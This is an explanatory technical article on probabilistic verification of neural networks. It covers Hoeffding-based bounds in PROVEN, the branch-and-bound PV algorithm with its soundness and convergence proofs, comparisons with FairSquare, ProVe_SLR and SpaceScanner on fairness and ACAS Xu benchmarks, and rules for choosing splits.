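This formula is one-dimensional however many inputs there are. It also handles correlated inputs directly, while computing the probability of a box requires a change of variables.

Suppose x1 and x2 each have mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.1. If they are independent, their sum has a standard deviation of 0.141 and exceeds 1.4 with probability 0.0023. If their correlation is 0.8, the standard deviation grows to 0.190 and the probability to about 0.018.

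Gaussian inputs can fall outside any finite box, and the lines for an unstable ReLU are valid only inside the box for which they were computed. If δ is the probability of falling outside, sound bounds have to allow for it:

P(high(X) < 0) - δ ≤ p ≤ P(low(X) < 0) + δ

In this example δ is negligible. The sides of the unit square are five standard deviations from the mean, so about one input pair in a million falls outside the square.

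Weng and colleagues leave δ out and write their Gaussian formula as an approximation. They limit the standard deviation so that 99.7% of the distribution lies inside the box, citing the rule that a Gaussian variable falls within three standard deviations of its mean 99.7% of the time. But that rule applies to a single input, and if an image has 784 independent pixels, all of them fall within three standard deviations only about 12% of the time. A box that extends five standard deviations in every direction holds more than 99.9% of such images but makes the linear bounds looser.

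If the inputs are independent but not Gaussian, a program can compute the exact distribution of their sum by convolution, combining their densities one at a time. For two uniform inputs, the sum has a triangular density between 0 and 2, and the probability that it exceeds 1.4 is 0.18. Convolution becomes harder with many inputs, so Weng and colleagues use an inequality then.

### Hoeffding's inequality

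Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that a sum of independent, bounded random numbers strays far from its expected value. Suppose that the inputs are independent and that each one always stays within ε of its mean. Let m again be the value of low at the mean input. If m is positive, then

P(low(X) < 0) ≤ exp(-m² / (2·ε²·(a1² + a2² + ... + an²)))

This is an upper bound on p. If m is zero or negative, the inequality gives no information and the upper bound is 1. A lower bound on p follows from high in the same way, but only if high is negative at the mean input. Since low is never above high, at most one of the two bounds is informative. For noise around a correctly classified image, only the upper bound can be informative.

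Weng and colleagues also assume that the noise is symmetric around its mean, which Hoeffding's inequality doesn't require. Independence matters much more. They remark that the result extends to correlated inputs if the sum is symmetric, but this cannot hold in general. If 784 inputs are all copies of one uniform number between 0 and 1, their average is that same number, which exceeds 0.55 with probability 0.45. For 784 independent inputs in the same range, each with mean 0.5, Hoeffding's inequality limits this probability to

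exp(-0.05² × 784 / (2 × 0.5²)) = exp(-3.92) ≈ 0.02

With only two inputs the inequality is very weak. The sum x1 + x2 has an expected value of 1, and the probability that it exceeds 1.4 is at most

exp(-0.4² / (2 × 0.5² × 2)) = exp(-0.16) ≈ 0.85

The true probability is 0.18.

Many inputs help because they rarely all take unfavorable values at once. A worst-case bound has to allow for exactly that. Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli (2025), in *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification*, give the standard formula, in which low can fall below its value at the center of the box by as much as

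ε·(|a1| + |a2| + ... + |an|)

Under independent noise, most of the pushes in one direction cancel pushes in the other. The typical change is at most about

ε·√(a1² + a2² + ... + an²)

If all n coefficients are equal, the worst case is √n times as large as this. The factor is 1.4 for two inputs and 28 for 784. If a few coefficients are much larger than the rest, there is less cancellation and the factor is smaller.

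To prove that p is at most 0.01%, Hoeffding's inequality requires m to be at least 4.3 times the typical change. A worst-case proof, which shows that p is 0, requires m to be at least √n times the typical change when the coefficients are equal. Hoeffding's inequality therefore works with a smaller m only when there are at least 19 inputs. An ACAS Xu network has five inputs, so proving the 0.01% bound with Hoeffding's inequality always requires a larger m than the worst-case proof, whatever the coefficients.

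Even with many inputs, the inequality can be far from exact because it uses only each input's range and has to hold for every distribution within that range. For example, the true probability that the average of 784 independent inputs exceeds 0.55 is less than one in a million if each input is uniform, but about 0.002 if each is 0 or 1 with equal probability.

### PROVEN's results on image classifiers

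Weng and colleagues tested PROVEN mainly on networks that classify handwritten digits (MNIST, 784 pixels per image) and small color photographs (CIFAR-10, 3,072 input values per image). Here f(x) is the score of the correct class minus the score of one rival class. They looked for the largest radius ε such that, when every pixel changes by a random amount of up to ε, the correct class provably keeps the higher score with a chosen probability. Pixel values span a range of 1, so a radius of 0.05 is 5% of it.

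Their comparison with CROWN's worst-case radius included these fully connected ReLU networks:

| Network | Worst case | At least 99.99% | At least 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 layers of 1,024 neurons | 0.03158 | 0.05560 | 0.05818 |
| MNIST, 3 layers of 1,024 neurons | 0.02397 | 0.03524 | 0.03601 |
| MNIST, 4 layers of 1,024 neurons | 0.00962 | 0.01288 | 0.01295 |
| CIFAR-10, 7 layers of 1,024 neurons | 0.00189 | 0.00209 | 0.00210 |

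Each radius is an average over 10 test images. Weng and colleagues call 99.99% a confidence level, but for bounded noise it is a sound bound on the probability itself and doesn't come from random samples. It means that p is at most 0.01%.

The paper describes the noise in the experiment as staying within the worst-case radius. If this were literally true, the larger radii would be pointless, because the worst-case proof already rules out violations within that radius. However, the paper's formula uses the same ε for the noise and the box, and the results make sense if the experiment did too.

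Accepting a 0.01% violation probability increased the radius by 76% for the two-layer network but by only about 11% for the seven-layer one. The largest gain in this comparison was for a two-layer convolutional network with the S-shaped arctan activation function. Its radius grew to 3.5 times the worst-case value. For a seven-layer convolutional network on larger images, the gain was less than 2%. Weng and colleagues suggest that the gains shrink with depth because the linear bounds become looser and the variance grows.

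The last column of the table supports the explanation about loose bounds. Lowering the required probability from 99.99% to 5% increases the two-layer network's radius by less than 5%, even though the value of m that Hoeffding's formula requires falls from 4.3 times the typical change to 0.3 times. But m is the value of low at the original image, and it drops as the box grows, because more neurons become unstable and their lines move further apart. Soon after the radius passes 0.058, m reaches 0 and the method can no longer prove anything, although the network still classifies the original image correctly.

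The choice of lines affected the 99.99% radius more than the worst-case radius. For the two-layer MNIST network, Fast-Lin's parallel lines gave a worst-case radius of 0.02904 and a 99.99% radius of 0.03572. Replacing them with CROWN's lines increased the worst-case radius by 9% and the 99.99% radius by 56%.

Weng and colleagues also tested the networks directly with random noise, using up to 300,000 samples on 100 correctly classified test images. For a two-layer convolutional ReLU network, uniform noise of up to 0.25 per pixel changed the classification of 25% of the images. Noise that moved every pixel by the full 0.25, up or down at random, changed the classification of 72%. Hoeffding's inequality gives the same guarantee for both kinds of noise because they have the same range. The 99.99% radius for this network was 0.064, about a quarter of the noise level in these tests.

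### Why more computing time doesn't tighten the bounds

PROVEN adds very little computation to a worst-case verifier. The verifier has already computed the coefficients of low and high, so PROVEN only inserts them into a formula and tries a few more radii. The drawback is that extra computing time helps little. A more accurate calculation of the half-space's probability can replace Hoeffding's inequality, and a search can improve the slopes, but both improvements soon reach a limit.

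In the small example, the upper bound is 0.68 even though the half-space probabilities are exact. Other linear functions do only slightly better. Any linear function that stays below f on the whole square must be at most 0.4 at three of the corners and at most -0.6 at (1, 1). Among the functions that meet these conditions, 0.4 - x1 and 0.4 - x2 give the smallest upper bound on p. Each is negative on 60% of the square, so no single linear function can give an upper bound below 0.6, although the true value of p is 0.18.

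The obstacle is that f is nonlinear, so linear bounds can't match it exactly. Wang and Tsiotras ran their own implementation of PROVEN, without a time limit, on 60 problems with very small networks. The task was to decide whether the property held with at least a required probability. PROVEN settled nine of the problems, while the three methods that split the problem into parts settled all 60.

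## Splitting the inputs and summing the regions

In the small example, no single linear function can bring the upper bound on p below 0.6. Splitting the square into pieces removes this limit, because each piece gets its own bounds and most pieces lie well away from the line where f changes sign. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2025) presents an algorithm called Probabilistic Verification (PV), which keeps splitting until the bounds settle the question or the user stops it. PV produced the bounds on the violation rates of the ACAS Xu networks N4,9 and N5,8.

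### Equal grids on the small example

The function f(x) = 0.4 - ReLU(x1 + x2 - 1) depends only on the sum of the inputs, and interval arithmetic bounds it exactly on any box. A box is therefore safe if x1 + x2 is at most 1.4 at its upper right corner, and it violates the property everywhere if the sum is above 1.4 at its lower left corner.

Boxes with side 1/4 divide the square into four columns and four rows. If i and j number them from 0 to 3, the sum is (i + j + 2)/4 at a box's upper right corner and (i + j)/4 at its lower left corner. The ten boxes where i + j is at most 3 are safe, and only the box with i = j = 3 is violating. The other five are undecided. Each box has probability 1/16, so

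1/16 ≤ p ≤ (1 + 5)/16

which puts p between 0.0625 and 0.375. The same count on finer grids gives tighter bounds around the true value of 0.18:

| Side | Boxes | Safe | Violating | Undecided | Bounds on p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 16 | 10 | 1 | 5 | 0.0625 to 0.375 |
| 1/8 | 64 | 49 | 6 | 9 | 0.094 to 0.234 |
| 1/16 | 256 | 201 | 36 | 19 | 0.141 to 0.215 |
| 1/32 | 1,024 | 814 | 171 | 39 | 0.167 to 0.205 |

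Halving the side of the boxes roughly halves the gap between the bounds but quadruples the number of boxes. Most of the new boxes are unnecessary, because they lie inside larger boxes already shown to be safe or violating. The undecided boxes form a narrow band along the line x1 + x2 = 1.4, and their number only about doubles.

A program can instead cut only the undecided boxes. Suppose it starts with the whole square and halves every undecided region in each round, alternating between x1 and x2. It reaches the four pairs of bounds in the table after bounding a total of 21, 45, 91 and 187 regions. This is more regions than the plain grid needs for side 1/4, because the program also has to bound the larger regions along the way, but less than a fifth of what the grid needs for side 1/32.

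### The main loop

PV follows the second approach. Written for the violation probability, its main loop is:

```
regions = {the whole input space}
S = 0
V = 0

repeat until stopped, or until no regions are left:
    batch = the N most probable regions (all of them if there are fewer)
    remove the batch from regions
    compute low ≤ f(x) ≤ high for every region in the batch

    for each region R in the batch:
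        if low ≥ 0:          S = S + P(R)
        else if high < 0:    V = V + P(R)
        else:                mark R for splitting

    report V ≤ p ≤ 1 - S
    cut each marked region in two and add both parts to regions
```

Boetius and colleagues' version of the loop bounds the probability that the property holds, so its lower bound is S and its upper bound is 1 - V. Any sound bounding method can compute low and high.

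PV processes regions in batches for speed, because modern processors can bound many regions at once. It picks the most probable regions, since deciding them would tighten the bounds the most. It also needs a rule for choosing which input to split.

On the small example, with batches of at least eight regions and cuts that alternate between the inputs, the first two rounds decide no regions, so the bounds on p stay at 0 and 1. In the third round, PV proves that the box where both inputs are at most 0.5 is safe, which lowers the upper bound to 0.75. Two more safe boxes in the fourth round lower it to 0.5. The fifth round finds the first violating box, and the bounds become 0.0625 and 0.375, as on the first grid.

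### Cutting different kinds of inputs

If a continuous input has finite limits in the region, PV cuts at their midpoint. If it has no limits, as with a Gaussian input, PV first cuts at 0. PV cuts a range from a to infinity at 2a or 1, whichever is larger, so the cuts above 0 fall at 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and the cuts below 0 mirror them.

These cuts quickly isolate the tails. For a Gaussian input with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the part above 8 has a probability of about 6 × 10⁻¹⁶. PV hardly ever selects that region again, and leaving it undecided adds almost nothing to the gap between the bounds. The rule depends on the input's units, so if a typical value is around 1,000,000, PV takes about 20 cuts to reach it.

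Even an unbounded region can sometimes be decided. If the inputs in the small example were Gaussian, the region where both are at most 0 would extend infinitely in two directions. But x1 + x2 - 1 is at most -1 everywhere in that region, so the neuron outputs 0, f(x) is 0.4 and the whole region is safe.

For an integer input, PV rounds the two sides of the cut to neighboring integers. For instance, it splits ages 17 to 34 into 17 to 25 and 26 to 34. After enough cuts, each range contains a single value.

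A categorical input such as marital status usually enters the network as several inputs, one for each category. Exactly one is 1 and the others are 0. A cut on "married" produces one region where that input is 1 and the others are 0, and a second region where it is 0 and the others are not yet fixed. Repeated cuts eventually produce a region where every category is 0, which PV discards because it describes nobody.

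Before those cuts, the box also contains impossible combinations, such as a person who is both married and divorced. The bounds on f have to hold for these too, so they can be looser than necessary, but they are still correct.

### Settling a fairness ratio

A property such as demographic parity involves several probabilities, and PV runs one copy of the main loop for each of them. The copies run in parallel and divide the input space in different ways. After each round, PV collects their latest bounds and uses interval arithmetic to bound the ratio

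(p1 × p4) / (p2 × p3)

where p1 and p3 are the probabilities of being in the disadvantaged or advantaged group and getting a "yes", and p2 and p4 are the probabilities of belonging to each group. If the ratio's lower bound is at least γ, the network meets the criterion. If its upper bound is below γ, the network fails. Otherwise all the loops continue.

The two group probabilities don't depend on the network, so one split on group membership gives each of them exactly. Bounding p1 and p3 is harder, and the required precision depends on how close the ratio is to γ.

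Suppose, as an invented example, that each group is half of the population, p1 is 0.17 and p3 is 0.20. The ratio is then 0.85. If the bounds on p1 and p3 extend by d on either side of the true values, PV can prove that the ratio is at least

(0.17 - d) / (0.20 + d)

This reaches 0.8 once d is about 0.0055. With p1 = 0.162, the ratio is 0.81 and d has to fall to about 0.0011. A network that narrowly meets the criterion can therefore take far more work than one that meets it comfortably.

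### Why the reported bounds are always correct

Throughout the run, the regions counted in S, those counted in V and those still on the list together cover every input that can occur, and they overlap only in sets of probability zero. The soundness proof relies on both facts.

Together, the regions in the list, S and V always cover every possible input, and any overlap between them has probability zero. This is true at the start, when the list contains only the whole input space. Moving a decided region from the list to S or V does not change what the regions cover. Cutting a region replaces it with two parts that cover the same possible inputs and share at most an edge of probability zero. The three masses therefore always add up to 1.

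The bounds on f are sound, so every verdict is correct. Correct verdicts and non-overlapping regions guarantee that V ≤ p ≤ V + U, so the inequality holds after every round.

Interval arithmetic preserves this guarantee for a fairness ratio, because correct bounds on all four probabilities give correct bounds on the ratio.

The proof works for any batch size, order of regions and choice of cuts, so a bad choice can slow PV without making a bound wrong. However, the proof assumes exact arithmetic. Boetius and colleagues point out that computers round their results and that PV does not yet allow for this, although an extension could.

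### When the bounds close in on the true value

A program that reported 0 ≤ p ≤ 1 forever would also be sound. Boetius and colleagues therefore prove that the undecided mass U falls toward 0 as PV keeps running, so the two bounds meet at p. The proof needs four conditions:

- The bounds on f converge to f(x) as a region shrinks to a single input x.
- PV eventually cuts every input that still has more than one possible value.
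- PV eventually selects every region that has a positive probability.
- The probability that f(X) is exactly 0 is zero.

Take an input x where f(x) is not 0. The second and third conditions ensure that PV keeps splitting the region containing x along every input dimension until it is as small as desired. As the region shrinks, its lower and upper bounds both approach f(x) by the first condition. Eventually the lower bound becomes positive if f(x) is positive, or the upper bound becomes negative if f(x) is negative. The region is then known to be safe or violating, respectively, and x permanently leaves the undecided part.

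Apart from a set of probability zero, inputs can stay undecided forever only if f(x) is exactly 0. The undecided part never grows, so U converges to the probability of the inputs that stay undecided forever, which is 0 by the fourth condition.

Interval arithmetic and CROWN both meet the first condition. The small example shows why the second matters. If a program cut only along x1, every region would be a strip running the full height of the square. Strips where x1 is at most 0.4 are safe, but all the others contain safe inputs near the bottom and violating inputs near the top. However many cuts the program made, the lower bound would stay at 0 and the upper bound would never drop below 0.6.

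The rule used in PV's experiments to choose which input to split does not guarantee the second condition, so the soundness proof covers those runs but the convergence proof does not. Boetius and colleagues also describe a variant that satisfies the condition by cutting the longest edge at regular intervals, and it performs about as well.

Selecting the most probable regions is enough to meet the third condition. Only finitely many regions can be ahead of a given region R at any time. PV either decides them or splits them into parts that eventually become less probable than R, so it eventually selects R. A program that always selected its newest region could keep splitting smaller and smaller boxes around one point of the boundary forever.

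The fourth condition rules out cases like

f(x) = ReLU(x1) - ReLU(x1)

with x1 between 0 and 1. This is 0 everywhere, so the property always holds and p is 0. On a region of width w, however, interval arithmetic gives bounds of -w and w. No region with a positive width is ever decided, and the bounds on p stay at 0 and 1. CROWN would cancel the two terms and prove the whole range safe at once, so convergence is still possible when the condition fails, but the proof no longer guarantees it.

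Boetius and colleagues' own fairness formulas, as written, violate the fourth condition. They express membership in the disadvantaged group as -a ≥ 0, where a is 1 for the advantaged group and 0 for everyone else, so the left-hand side is exactly 0 for every disadvantaged person. This does little harm, because splitting once on a makes the bounds on that term exact. Using 0.5 - a instead would satisfy the condition and select the same people.

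Boetius and colleagues suggest a more general remedy: require f(x) ≥ ε for some tiny positive ε. A ReLU network has only finitely many flat pieces, so with continuous inputs only finitely many values of f can have positive probability, and almost any ε avoids them. This makes the requirement slightly stricter, because inputs where f(x) lies between 0 and ε now count as violations.

If every input has finitely many possible values, PV can eventually split every undecided region until each part contains a single combination of values. Its bounds on f are then exact, so no region stays undecided and PV computes p exactly in finite time, even if f is often 0.

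Convergence isn't enough to answer every yes-or-no question about p. In the small example, the grid with side 1/16 proves that the property does not hold with probability at least 0.9, because V is 0.141 and at most 0.1 is allowed. To prove that it does hold with probability at least 0.8, the grid needs a side of 1/64, which lowers the upper bound to 0.190. If the required probability is exactly 0.82, no grid is fine enough, because the upper bound approaches 0.18 without reaching it. Boetius and colleagues' completeness theorem therefore excludes exact ties like this, for single probabilities and for fairness ratios.

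### From logical solvers to bound propagation

PV's closest predecessor is FairSquare, which Albarghouthi, D'Antoni and colleagues published in 2017 to verify the fairness of decision-making programs. As Boetius and colleagues describe it, FairSquare divided the input space into boxes, added up their probabilities and refined the bounds until they settled a fairness ratio. PV's rule of taking the most probable regions first also comes from FairSquare. The main difference is that FairSquare finds decided boxes with an SMT solver, a general program that searches for values satisfying a set of logical and arithmetic constraints. This takes much more computation than PV's bound propagation.

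*Probabilistic symbolic analysis of neural networks* (Converse, Filieri and colleagues, 2020) divides the inputs another way, by the network's response to them. Its program, SpaceScanner, runs the network on a concrete input and records the response as a set of constraints that covers every input with the same response. It skips inputs whose response it has already seen. It then computes sound bounds on the probability of the recorded sets, and the bounds tighten as it explores more responses.

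The regions in this approach are polytopes, shapes with flat sides at any angle. In the small example, two polytopes are enough. In one, the neuron outputs 0, and in the other, f(x) = 1.4 - x1 - x2. The violating part of the second is exactly the triangle, so no part of the input space is left undecided. But the probability of a polytope is much harder to compute than that of a box.

In 2023, Marzari and colleagues showed how to count violations with any existing yes-or-no verifier. For each region, their algorithm puts two questions to the verifier:

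- Does the region contain an input that violates the property?
- Does it contain an input that meets the property?

The algorithm checks whether a region contains inputs that violate the property and inputs that meet it. If none violate it, the region is safe. If none meet it, the region is violating. If the region contains both kinds, the algorithm cuts it in half and checks each half. At the end, the violation rate is the total size of the violating regions divided by the size of the whole input space.

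With a complete verifier, this algorithm never splits a region that is wholly safe or wholly violating. PV sometimes splits such regions because its bounds are too loose to decide them at once. However, each verifier query is an NP-complete problem, which can take far longer than bound propagation.

An exact count also requires a finite number of possible inputs, so Marzari and colleagues round the inputs to a grid, although they consider this unnecessary if the verifier can handle continuous values. In the small example, the algorithm would never stop cutting continuous inputs, even with a perfect verifier, because some boxes would always straddle the slanted line. On a grid of points spaced 0.01 apart, it would stop and find 1,830 violations among 10,201 points. The exact rate for the grid is therefore 17.94%, slightly below the true 18%.

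Marzari and colleagues proved that counting violating inputs is #P-complete. The class #P consists of counting problems in which any proposed solution is easy to check. Katz and colleagues had translated logical formulas into networks to prove that yes-or-no verification is NP-complete. Marzari and colleagues showed that this translation matches each assignment that makes the formula true with exactly one violating input. An efficient method for counting violations would therefore also count these assignments efficiently, which nobody knows how to do.

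The repeated calls to the verifier made exact counting infeasible even for moderately large networks. Later that year, Marzari, Roncolato and Farinelli presented a faster program, ProVe_SLR, which uses bound propagation and processes many regions in parallel. It is still designed to compute the exact rate. PV uses similar techniques but reports bounds after every round, so a user who needs only a rough answer can stop much earlier. The #P result applies to PV's problem too, but Boetius and colleagues note that it doesn't determine which problems are solvable in practice.

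### How fast PV is

Boetius and colleagues compared PV with FairSquare, ProVe_SLR and SpaceScanner. The measurements below are from their January 2025 preprint. In the abstract of the conference version, they summarize the improvement as going from "tens of minutes to tens of seconds". They ran PV on a desktop with an Intel i7-4820K processor, 32 GB of memory and no GPU.

The comparison with FairSquare is the most direct, because both programs ran on the same machine. The benchmark has 18 problems, one for each combination of three networks, two fairness criteria and three input distributions. The networks have two or three inputs and a single layer of one or two neurons. All inputs except a person's sex are unbounded. One criterion is demographic parity, and the other applies the same ratio only to people who count as qualified, which here depends on age.

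With a limit of 15 minutes per problem, PV solved all 18 and FairSquare solved 14. PV needed less than a minute for each of the four that FairSquare couldn't finish. On the problems that both programs solved, the running times were:

| Program | Median | Mean | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|
| PV | 4 seconds | 5 seconds | 17 seconds |
| FairSquare | 44 seconds | 109 seconds | 657 seconds |

PV solved only 14 problems, the same number as FairSquare, when it used interval arithmetic instead of CROWN, so replacing the SMT solver was not enough by itself to solve more. These networks are so small that the test gives little indication of how PV would perform on larger ones.

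The ACAS Xu networks are a harder test, with five inputs and 300 hidden neurons. For property 2, which forbids the advice "clear of conflict" from having the highest score when the intruder is distant and slow, Boetius and colleagues compared PV's bounds with exact violation rates from ProVe_SLR:

| Network | PV after 10 seconds | PV after 1 minute | PV after 1 hour | Exact rate | Time for exact rate |
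|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N4,3 | 0.17% to 2.92% | 0.61% to 2.26% | 1.12% to 1.75% | 1.43% | 8 h 46 min |
| N4,9 | 0.00% to 3.31% | 0.00% to 1.55% | 0.08% to 0.29% | 0.15% | 12 h 21 min |
| N5,8 | 0.90% to 4.13% | 1.55% to 3.10% | 1.97% to 2.57% | 2.20% | 4 h 35 min |

After an hour, the lower and upper bounds for each network are less than 0.7 percentage points apart. The ranges for the three networks no longer overlap, so PV has proved that N4,9 has the lowest violation rate and N5,8 the highest. Ranking the networks doesn't require their exact rates, but the exact rate would matter to someone interested in N4,9 alone, because its upper bound of 0.29% is still almost twice the true value.

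The times are not directly comparable. Boetius and colleagues took those for ProVe_SLR from the paper that introduced it, whose experiments ran on more powerful hardware. The hardware difference makes PV's results more impressive, but ProVe_SLR also solved a more demanding problem. PV's progress slows considerably after the first minute. Increasing the computing time 360-fold, from 10 seconds to an hour, shrank the gap between the bounds by a factor of about 4 for N4,3, 5 for N5,8 and 16 for N4,9.

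All the exact rates lie within PV's bounds. This is useful evidence that the two programs measured the same thing, because the preprint's formula for property 2 contains a mistake. The formula's value, f(x), can never be negative, so no input can meet the violation condition f(x) < 0. But the preprint's next line rewrites that condition as -f(x) ≥ 0, which also includes f(x) = 0. Since f(x) is 0 exactly when "clear of conflict" has the highest score, the rewritten condition describes the right set of inputs.

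To compare PV with SpaceScanner, Boetius and colleagues repeated a robustness experiment on the ACAS Xu network N1,1. They started from 25 reference inputs, five for each piece of advice. Around each one, the distance and angle to the intruder varied uniformly by up to 5% of their full ranges, while the other three inputs stayed fixed. PV then bounded the probability of each of the five pieces of advice, for a total of 125 problems.

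PV took an average of 21 seconds per problem, with a median of 6 seconds and a maximum of 209. SpaceScanner's reported average is 33 minutes, about 94 times as long, on a faster computer. SpaceScanner's code was not public, so Boetius and colleagues could not run it themselves. The networks' training data was not available either, so they chose the reference inputs at random, and the two programs did not solve exactly the same problems. These differences probably don't explain a factor of 94. However, only two inputs varied in this test, so PV only had to split a rectangle rather than a five-dimensional box.

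## Choosing which region to split, and where

PV's main loop leaves open which region to take next and how to split a region that the bounds don't decide. *Closing the Loop* (2026), a paper on systems controlled by neural networks, describes the same two choices for branch and bound in general. Poor choices can leave much of the input space undecided after hours of computing, though the bounds on p remain correct.

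### Which region to take next

PV selects the most probable regions first. If the inputs are continuous and uniform, every midpoint cut halves a region's probability, so PV works through the regions round by round. The rule matters more for uneven distributions, where two regions of the same size can have very different probabilities.

When bounding a probability, the order in which regions are split determines how tight the bounds are when the user stops the computation. The order hardly changes the total work of a yes-or-no verifier that proves a property, because it must decide every region.

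The drawback of PV's rule is that a region's probability doesn't indicate how many more cuts the region needs. Suppose region A has probability 0.64 and lies along the boundary where f changes sign, so that no part of it with a probability of 0.01 or more is decidable. Region B has probability 0.009, and a single bound calculation would prove it safe. If each cut halves the probability, a program that takes one region at a time makes 127 cuts in A before it reaches B, and none of them improves the bounds on p. PV can't select B first for being easy, because it bounds a region only after selecting it. Large batches reduce the problem. With batches of 100 regions, PV would bound A and B together in the first round.

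Wang and Tsiotras use a different rule for the regions in their method, which come from splitting on neurons. They compute a lower and an upper bound on the probability within each region, and split the region where these two are furthest apart. The small example, f(x) = 0.4 - ReLU(x1 + x2 - 1), shows how much this can change the order. Cut the unit square into four quarters. The lower left quarter is safe, and the other three are undecided with probability 0.25 each, so PV's rule ranks them equally. Half-space bounds on each quarter give a different picture:

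- In the upper right quarter the neuron is stable, so the linear bounds are exact. The violating part has probability 0.17, and further cuts would gain nothing.
- In each of the other two undecided quarters, the violating part has a probability between 0.005 and 0.02 (with slope 1 for the lower line). The gap is 0.015, so these are the ones to cut.

Adding these up already shows that p is between 0.18 and 0.21. But the program then has to compute the probability of a box with a slanted piece cut off, which is usually much harder than for a whole box.

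### Which input to cut

The simplest rule cuts the longest edge of the box in half. This keeps boxes from becoming long and thin, but the choice of edge depends on the units. If one input is a distance from 0 to 60,760 feet and another is an angle from -π to π, the program cuts the distance 14 times before it cuts the angle. Rescaling the inputs to equal ranges fixes this, but the rule then treats all inputs as equally important.

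Suppose the small example had a third input, also uniform between 0 and 1, that didn't affect f. The longest-edge rule would cut it as often as the other two. With boxes of side 1/32, there would be 1,248 undecided boxes instead of 39, and the bounds on p would be the same.

Boetius and colleagues therefore prefer a rule called BaBSB, which they adapted from Bunel and colleagues' yes-or-no verifier. For each input, the program tries out a cut and bounds f on both halves with interval arithmetic. It then computes

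score = max(best lower bound, -(best upper bound))

where the best lower bound is the higher of the two halves' lower bounds, and the best upper bound is the lower of their upper bounds. A high score means that one half is close to being provably safe or provably violating. The program makes the cut with the highest score and runs CROWN on the two new regions.

Take the small example with the useless third input, and the region where x2 is between 0.5 and 1 and the other two inputs are between 0 and 1:

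| Cut | Bounds on f in the lower half | Bounds on f in the upper half | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 at 0.5 | -0.1 to 0.4 | -0.6 to 0.4 | -0.1 |
| x2 at 0.75 | -0.35 to 0.4 | -0.6 to 0.4 | -0.35 |
| x3 at 0.5 | -0.6 to 0.4 | -0.6 to 0.4 | -0.4 |

BaBSB cuts x1. The longest-edge rule can't choose between x1 and x3, because both edges have length 1.

Bunel and colleagues' version uses only lower bounds and picks the cut that gives the worse half the highest lower bound. This suits a yes-or-no verifier, which has to prove both halves safe. When the goal is to bound a probability, settling one half is enough to tighten the bounds, and a violating half is as useful as a safe one.

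An ACAS Xu network has five inputs, so BaBSB needs ten interval calculations to choose each cut, and each takes much less computation than a run of CROWN. But interval bounds can be very loose in deep networks, which makes the scores less useful for choosing a cut. Boetius and colleagues round the bounds to four decimal places and break ties at random, because otherwise the program might cut the same input repeatedly. The score also doesn't account for probability, so a cut can score well even if the half that is nearly decided has almost no probability.

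### Guarantees and performance

PV's convergence proof requires a rule that eventually cuts every input. Always cutting the longest edge meets this requirement, but BaBSB doesn't, because the same input could get the highest score every time. Boetius and colleagues restore the guarantee by using BaBSB at most levels of splitting and cutting the longest edge at the others, for example at every tenth level.

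They compared the three rules on the same 18 fairness problems as in the comparison with FairSquare, with CROWN bounds and the same time limit:

| Rule | Convergence proof applies | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Longest edge | Yes | 8 |
| BaBSB | No | 18 |
| BaBSB, with the longest edge every tenth level | Yes | 18 |

The compromise took slightly longer per problem than BaBSB alone. The longest-edge rule was the fastest on four easy problems. PV solved 14 of the 18 problems with BaBSB and the much looser interval bounds, so choosing a good input to split mattered more on these problems than having tight bounds.

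These problems may be especially bad for the longest-edge rule. Every input is unbounded except a person's sex, which is binary and has an edge of length 1. The rule would therefore leave sex uncut until every other edge was at most 1 long, even though the fairness ratio depends directly on sex. The networks are also tiny, so the size of the effect may not carry over to larger ones. Some evidence from yes-or-no verification suggests that the choice of which input to split matters for ACAS Xu too. *Optimized Symbolic Interval Propagation for Neural Network Verification* (Kern, Kleine Büning and Sinz, 2022) reports faster verification of those networks with a new splitting rule, although the rule was combined with several other improvements.

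### Using samples to place the cuts

For bounded continuous inputs, all these rules cut at the midpoint. In the small example, only the lower left quarter can be proved safe after two rounds of midpoint cuts, so p could still be as high as 0.75. Two better-placed cuts lower this bound to 0.36. With a cut at x2 = 0.4, the strip below it can be proved safe, which has an area of 0.4. Cutting the rest at x1 = 0.4 gives another safe box with an area of 0.24.

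Finding such cuts requires a rough idea of where f changes sign. In April 2026, Li and colleagues proposed getting this from random samples. Their method repeats five steps:

1. Take the undecided region with the highest probability.
2. Draw sample points in it, some from the input distribution and some uniformly, and run the network on each.
3. If both safe and violating points turn up, discard most of those far from the boundary and draw new ones.
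4. Fit a regression tree to the points. Its leaves are the new regions.
5. Run CROWN on each leaf. Safe leaves add to S, violating leaves add to V, and the others go back on the list.

In step 2, the points sampled from the input distribution show where large amounts of probability lie, and the points sampled uniformly also cover the edges of the region.

In step 3, computing a point's distance to the boundary in the input space would be difficult, so Li and colleagues use the network's output instead. They treat a point x as close to the boundary if f(x) is close to 0. The program ranks the points from closest to furthest and keeps the point with rank r with probability exp(-r). Taken literally, this formula keeps fewer than two points per batch on average, however large the batch is, so the actual program may scale the ranks differently. If the program still has too few points after a set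 number of attempts, it fills the rest of the sample with unfiltered points.

A regression tree predicts a number by asking a series of questions such as "is x2 at most 0.4?". Each question cuts a box in two along one input, so the leaves are boxes too. The fitting procedure looks for cuts that leave similar outputs on the same side. Li and colleagues choose the cut that minimizes

impurity = (n₁·Var₁ + n₂·Var₂) / L^α

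where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of points on the two sides, Var₁ and Var₂ are the variances of their outputs, and L is the spread of the points along the input being cut. With α = 0 this is the standard formula for regression trees. A larger α favors cuts across wide inputs, which keeps the boxes from becoming too thin. Li and colleagues ended up using α = 0.05, which is a very mild preference: an input with twice the spread gets an advantage of only about 3.5%. Their trees ask up to five questions in a row, so one step can replace a region with as many as 32 new ones.

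### Why the bounds stay sound

The samples affect only the choice of where to split. Even if a thousand sampled points in a leaf are all safe, the leaf counts toward S only if CROWN proves that f is at least 0 throughout it. Otherwise, its whole probability stays in U. An unlucky sample can therefore waste time but can't make the bounds wrong, so they hold without a confidence level.

A slightly misplaced cut can easily waste time. If the tree cuts the small example at x2 = 0.41 instead of 0.4, the strip below the cut contains a violating triangle with an area of 0.00005. CROWN can't prove the strip safe, so its entire area of 0.41 stays undecided until another cut separates the corner containing the triangle. Li and colleagues noticed the same problem in their experiments, where some boxes barely touched the boundary but still needed many more cuts. They suggest shrinking such boxes directly.

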